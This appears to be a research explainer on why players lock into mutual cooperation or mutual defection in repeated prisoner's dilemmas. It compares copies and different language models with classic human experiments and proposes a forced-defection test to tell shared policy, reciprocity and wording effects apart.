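
When players change partners each round, the two players' records also no longer mirror each other. A player who retaliates may then punish someone who has always cooperated, whereas in a fixed pair retaliation reaches the player who defected.

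When players use grim trigger, one error in a fixed pair leads at most two players into permanent defection. If partners change and each player reacts to its own past games, everyone who meets a defector starts defecting against later partners, so a single error can eventually end cooperation in the whole group. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which players see their new partner's past games, which lets them retaliate only against those who have defected. The most effective methods in their comparison were contracts that attach payments to particular moves, and mediators that choose moves for the players who delegate to them.

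## Does lock-in come from the players being identical?

Pairs of different models can lock in too, so the players being identical can't be the only cause. Lock-in has three possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same game.

- **Shared policy.** Two copies match because the same policy responds to the same record in both seats.
- **Reciprocity.** Each player tends to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, so whichever pattern starts first keeps itself going. The players don't have to be alike in any other way.
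- **A common response to the wording.** The prompt leads each player to favour one move, and each repeats it whatever the other does.

In the table, models "behave alike" if they have similar cooperation rates after each outcome.

| Explanation | Two copies | Different models that behave alike | Different models that behave differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | Long matching runs | Shorter runs, unless the models agree at every single history | Early splits and little lock-in |
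| Reciprocity | Lock-in if the model reciprocates | As much lock-in as between copies | Lock-in if both reciprocate, even if their openings differ |
| Response to the wording | Both repeat the favoured move | Both repeat the same move | One exploits the other for as long as the game lasts, if they favour different moves |

All three explanations predict long runs between copies, so self-play alone can't distinguish them. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's cross-play games, the three larger models cooperated with one another as steadily as with copies of themselves, so the players didn't have to be identical. The same models mostly defected against Llama-3-8B, and a fixed response to the wording wouldn't produce that difference. But their steady cooperation disappeared when the moves were called Circle and Square. The wording may have decided how the games began, and reciprocity may have kept them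 going.

### Lock-in between unrelated players

Suppose two otherwise unrelated players each cooperate in round 1 with 60% probability, independently of each other, and both follow grim trigger afterwards. In 0.6² = 36% of games, both cooperate in round 1 and continue to cooperate for good. In the other 64%, at least one defects in round 1 and both defect from round 2 onwards. Every game has locked in by round 2, as it would between two copies of one player with this policy.

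The players can also differ in how often they cooperate in the opening round. If one does so in 90% of games and the other in 30%, both do so in 27% of games, and the remaining 73% end in mutual defection.

| Opening cooperation | Ends in mutual cooperation | Ends in mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies at 90% | 81% | 19% |
| Two copies at 30% | 9% | 91% |
| One player of each kind | 27% | 73% |

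Here the pairing changes which outcome the players reach, but not whether they lock in. Copies reach mutual cooperation in an average of 45% of games (81% for one player and 9% for the other), compared with 27% for the mixed pair. For any two opening probabilities *p* and *r*, the average of *p*² and *r*² exceeds *pr* by (*p* − *r*)²/2. Players whose opening probabilities differ will therefore cooperate more in self-play than in cross-play on average, even if none can recognise its copy.

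### People who settle into the same pattern

Psychologists have also seen lock-in between people. The term dates back at least to 1965, when Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues described a "lock-in phenomenon" in repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*. They paired 128 male students who didn't know each other, and the two students in each pair played 55 rounds without seeing or talking to each other.

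Their game allowed degrees of cooperation. Each player had 20 chips and decided how many to turn from white to blue. A player who turned *x* chips while the other turned *y* earned 2*y* − *x*. Each chip a player turned therefore lowered that player's earnings by 1 unit and raised the other's by 2.

Pilisuk and colleagues classified the pairs by their last five rounds. In a pair of "Doves", both players turned at least 15 chips every time and averaged at least 17. In a pair of "Hawks", both turned at most 5 and averaged fewer than 3. Of the 64 pairs, 26 were Doves, 17 were Hawks and 21 were in between. If the players had chosen numbers at random, fewer than one pair in 100,000 would have met either standard.

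Five rounds is a short test of stability, and a few pairs met one of the standards earlier but later stopped meeting it. Still, two thirds of the pairs ended near one extreme or the other, even though no two players were copies of each other.

Partners also didn't have to be similar to begin with. Pilisuk and colleagues measured five traits, including self-acceptance and willingness to take risks, and scored how closely each pair matched. The score didn't predict which pairs became Doves or Hawks. Pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to become Doves, but this was one of several comparisons.

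The presentation of the game also seemed to matter. In one version, the players turned their chips in twenty small steps instead of all at once, with no feedback until the end. The choices and payoffs were the same in both versions, but pairs that started with the gradual one tended to produce more Doves. A change that doesn't affect the incentives can therefore affect which outcome people reach, as changes of wording do with language models.

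### Three hundred rounds

Anatol Rapoport, one of the researchers in that experiment, also published the book *Prisoner's Dilemma* with Albert Chammah in 1965. Their pairs played 300 rounds. *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes* (Santa-Barbara, 1971) identifies the most striking feature of their data as the "lock-in effect", in which most rounds by the end were either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

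The book doesn't give the number of pairs that reached each outcome. As an indication, Santa-Barbara cites another 300-round experiment, by Amnon Rapoport and Mowshowitz, in which 14 of 38 players cooperated in at least 80% of rounds and 5 in at most 20%. The other 19 fell in between, but these percentages are averages over the whole game. A pair that alternated for 150 rounds and then cooperated for 150 would also fall in between, despite having locked in.

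Rapoport and Chammah reported that after mutual cooperation, people cooperated again about 65% of the time at first and 80% to 90% of the time later. Even if every player always had a 90% chance of cooperating again, cooperative runs would last only about five rounds on average, since 1/(1 − 0.9²) is 5.3.

Kaplowitz, reviewing the book for *The Michigan Daily* in 1970, notes that its Markov model failed mainly because people locked into cooperation more than the model predicted. One possible reason is that an average hides differences between pairs. If each player cooperates after mutual cooperation at a rate of 0.99 in half the pairs and 0.81 in the other half, the average is 0.90, but runs of mutual cooperation last about 50 rounds in the first half and 3 in the second.

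Partners also became very similar. The correlation between their overall cooperation rates was above 0.9, according to Kaplowitz's review. Santa-Barbara reports an average correlation of 0.79 between their rates of cooperating after mutual cooperation, whereas the correlation for cooperating after being exploited was often negative. The similarity in overall play arose through the interaction, so it was at least partly a result of lock-in and not its cause. Two different language models may likewise cooperate at similar rates when they play each other but have quite different policies.

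In his own experiments, Santa-Barbara found that pairs reaching stable cooperation had usually gone through a period in which one player cooperated more often than the other. The successful pairs also retaliated against defection. This combination, which he calls "cautious trust", requires the players to behave differently for a while. Two copies with a symmetric history can do that only after a chance difference in their moves or an error.

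In *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018) repeated the 300-round design with computers. Average cooperation didn't decline until the last few rounds. They also confirmed an older finding that pairs of men cooperated considerably more than pairs of women. Lock-in could produce a steady average, but so could pairs that keep changing their moves.

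### What happens when retaliation is harder

If reciprocity causes lock-in, then lock-in should weaken when players can't respond to each other's behavior. Rapoport, Diekmann and Franzen (1995), in *Experiments with Social Traps IV*, tested this by having people play repeated rounds with the other members of a group in turn. Lock-in was prominent when players learned how their current partner had treated others, but not when they lacked this information.

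The researchers explain the two kinds of lock-in differently, but neither explanation requires the players to be identical. Mutual cooperation lasts because players learn that defecting is likely to bring retaliation, and mutual defection lasts because the first player to cooperate risks being exploited.

People also cooperate less when they keep changing partners. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) reports cooperation rates over 100 rounds of 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones.

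Gao and Raffo used those human results as a benchmark for their five small models. In their shuffled game, the opponent had no memory, so it couldn't retaliate. Qwen 2.5 7B still cooperated in every round, Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini MoE's rose from 28% to 50%.

These models seem to have default moves that depend little on whether the opponent can reciprocate. But Qwen 2.5 7B earned 300 points in the shuffled game, the total for 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, so it never faced a defection there and might have retaliated if it had.

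Varying the chance of another round also tests for reciprocity. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compares six language models with people from an earlier experiment. The people cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was 50%, and 38% when it was 75%. When they knew there would be exactly four rounds, the average length at a 75% chance, they cooperated only 21% of the time. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) also finds, across many experiments, that people are more likely to cooperate when repeated play makes cooperation an equilibrium.

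The models that Zheng and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) also cooperated more when another round was possible, but they followed such rules more rigidly than people did and adapted less to changes in the game.

Kasberger and colleagues had two agents running GPT-3.5, an older model, play each other. The agents cooperated at high rates almost regardless of the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating, which fits a default tendency to cooperate better than deterrence.

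### People playing GPT-5.2

A person and a language model are very different players. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play either GPT-5.2 or each other. Each person played seven repeated games, with an 80% chance of another round after each round. Of the people who played GPT-5.2, some couldn't chat with it, some could chat before each game, and some could chat before every round. People who played each other could always chat before every round.

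| Partner and communication | How often people cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no messages | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 77% |

GPT-5.2 usually opened with cooperation, and tit-for-tat described its play best. Without messages, most people's choices fitted either constant defection or grim trigger. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection leads to mutual defection from round 2, while grim trigger leads to mutual cooperation from the start. Players with different policies can therefore lock into either mutual defection or mutual cooperation. These outcomes are predictions from the fitted strategies, not counts of games, and the games lasted only five rounds on average.

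The comparison between partners also shows that similar cooperation rates don't establish a common cause. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. But their estimated strategies differed greatly. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against GPT-5.2, at 40%, and tit-for-tat was absent. Against another person, 40% of players fitted tit-for-tat and 15% unconditional cooperation.

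These strategies lead to the same moves until a player defects. Anwar and Georgalos point out that there were few defections, so their data can't cleanly distinguish a person who would always cooperate from one who would retaliate. The experiment also had no games in which two people played without exchanging messages, so it can't show how the partner's identity affects play without communication.

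### What identity does add

When both players have made the same moves so far, two copies of a model with equivalent prompts have the same probability of cooperating, so they make different moves in the next round at most half the time. This limit doesn't apply to two different models.

Copies of a model can also agree at more histories than different models with the same cooperation rate. Suppose a model always cooperates at 90% of symmetric histories and always defects at the other 10%, so its copies always match. A second model might also defect at 10% of histories, but at an unrelated set of them. The two models would then match at 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of histories.

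Cooperative runs also end differently. The copies in this example go straight from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the two different models leave mutual cooperation, one of them nearly always defects alone. So if both players often switched from cooperation to defection in the same round, with no announced last round to explain it, that would be evidence that a shared policy has an effect beyond average cooperation rates.

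At the start of the game, two copies of the same model have equal expected payoffs over the whole game if their seats, prompts and payoffs are equivalent. Once one copy has exploited the other, their expected payoffs for the remaining rounds can differ.

The probability of a complete game between copies is the product of the probabilities of all the moves, each given the record shown to the player making it. If we swap the two players' moves in every round, each copy is shown the record that the other was shown before. Both copies have the same policy, so the product contains the same numbers in a different order. The swapped game is therefore equally likely, with the payoffs reversed, so copy 1 is as likely to win by 20 points as copy 2 is.

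In Llama 3.3 70B's answers, after a split, the exploited copy cooperates with probability 0.26 and the exploiter defects with probability 0.02. The same split therefore repeats with probability 0.26 × 0.02, or about 0.005, whichever copy was exploited.

This rules out a systematic advantage for either copy. Since a pair earns at most 6 points a round, each copy can expect to average at most 3, whereas a player who exploits a different model can average up to 5.

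Single games can still be extremely unequal. Suppose two copies of a strategy play each other, and the strategy keeps cooperating after being exploited and keeps defecting after exploiting the other player. One error can lead to 100 rounds in which one copy earns 500 points and the other earns nothing. Their expected payoffs are equal only because each copy is equally likely to be the exploiter.

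Equal payoffs also require a symmetric game. In matching pennies, Player A won every round against its copy at temperature zero because the two seats had different goals. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, so if one seat earns more over many games between copies, some difference between the prompts is probably affecting the moves.

### A test that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could start every game with a record of five rounds of mutual cooperation and then force one defection. The program would record a defection for one player, whatever that player had answered, and then let both play another 30 rounds freely. It would do this in three kinds of pair:

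- two copies of one model
- two different models with similar conditional cooperation rates
- two different models with clearly different rates

The experimenter would first have to measure each model's cooperation rates after CC, CD, DC and DD, using the same prompt format as in the games. All four rates matter. In Pal and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rates after three of the outcomes, but after mutual defection Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 42% of the time and GPT-4o never did. That difference determines whether their copies ever recover from mutual defection. If no two models are close enough on every rate, the experimenter can instead compare each pair's results with the results predicted from that pair's own rates.

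Two more sets of games would help interpret the results. One would have no forced defection, to measure how long cooperation lasts undisturbed. In the other, the program would force both players to defect in the same round, which keeps the history symmetric. Going by Claude Sonnet 4's one-round answers, its copies never recover from a defection by one player, because they keep swapping roles, but both would cooperate in the round after a joint defection.

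Each pair should also play in both seat orders, and each player should make the forced defection equally often. Some games should use the words Cooperate and Defect. Others should use neutral labels, each standing for cooperation in half of those games. Within a game, both players should see the same labels in the same order. Every prompt should describe the opponent in the same way.

| Main cause | After one forced defection | Copies compared with similar models | Effect of new labels |
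|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | Matching becomes less frequent, but not after a joint defection | Copies match more often | Copies still match, perhaps on another move |
| Reciprocity | Retaliation follows, and recovery depends on the conditional rates | Both recover about equally often | Little change |
| Response to the wording | Both soon return to the favoured move | Little difference if both favour the same move | The favoured move changes or disappears |

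The results should include each game's outcome: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, alternating exploitation, one-sided exploitation or no stable pattern. An average cooperation rate can't distinguish these outcomes. Games that haven't recovered by the last round also need a separate count, because leaving them out would make the average recovery time look too short.

The number of games determines how small a difference the test can detect. If copies recover in 50% of games and similar models in 70%, an experimenter needs about 93 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Playing more rounds per game doesn't make up for having too few games, because once a pair has locked in, each further round mostly repeats the last.
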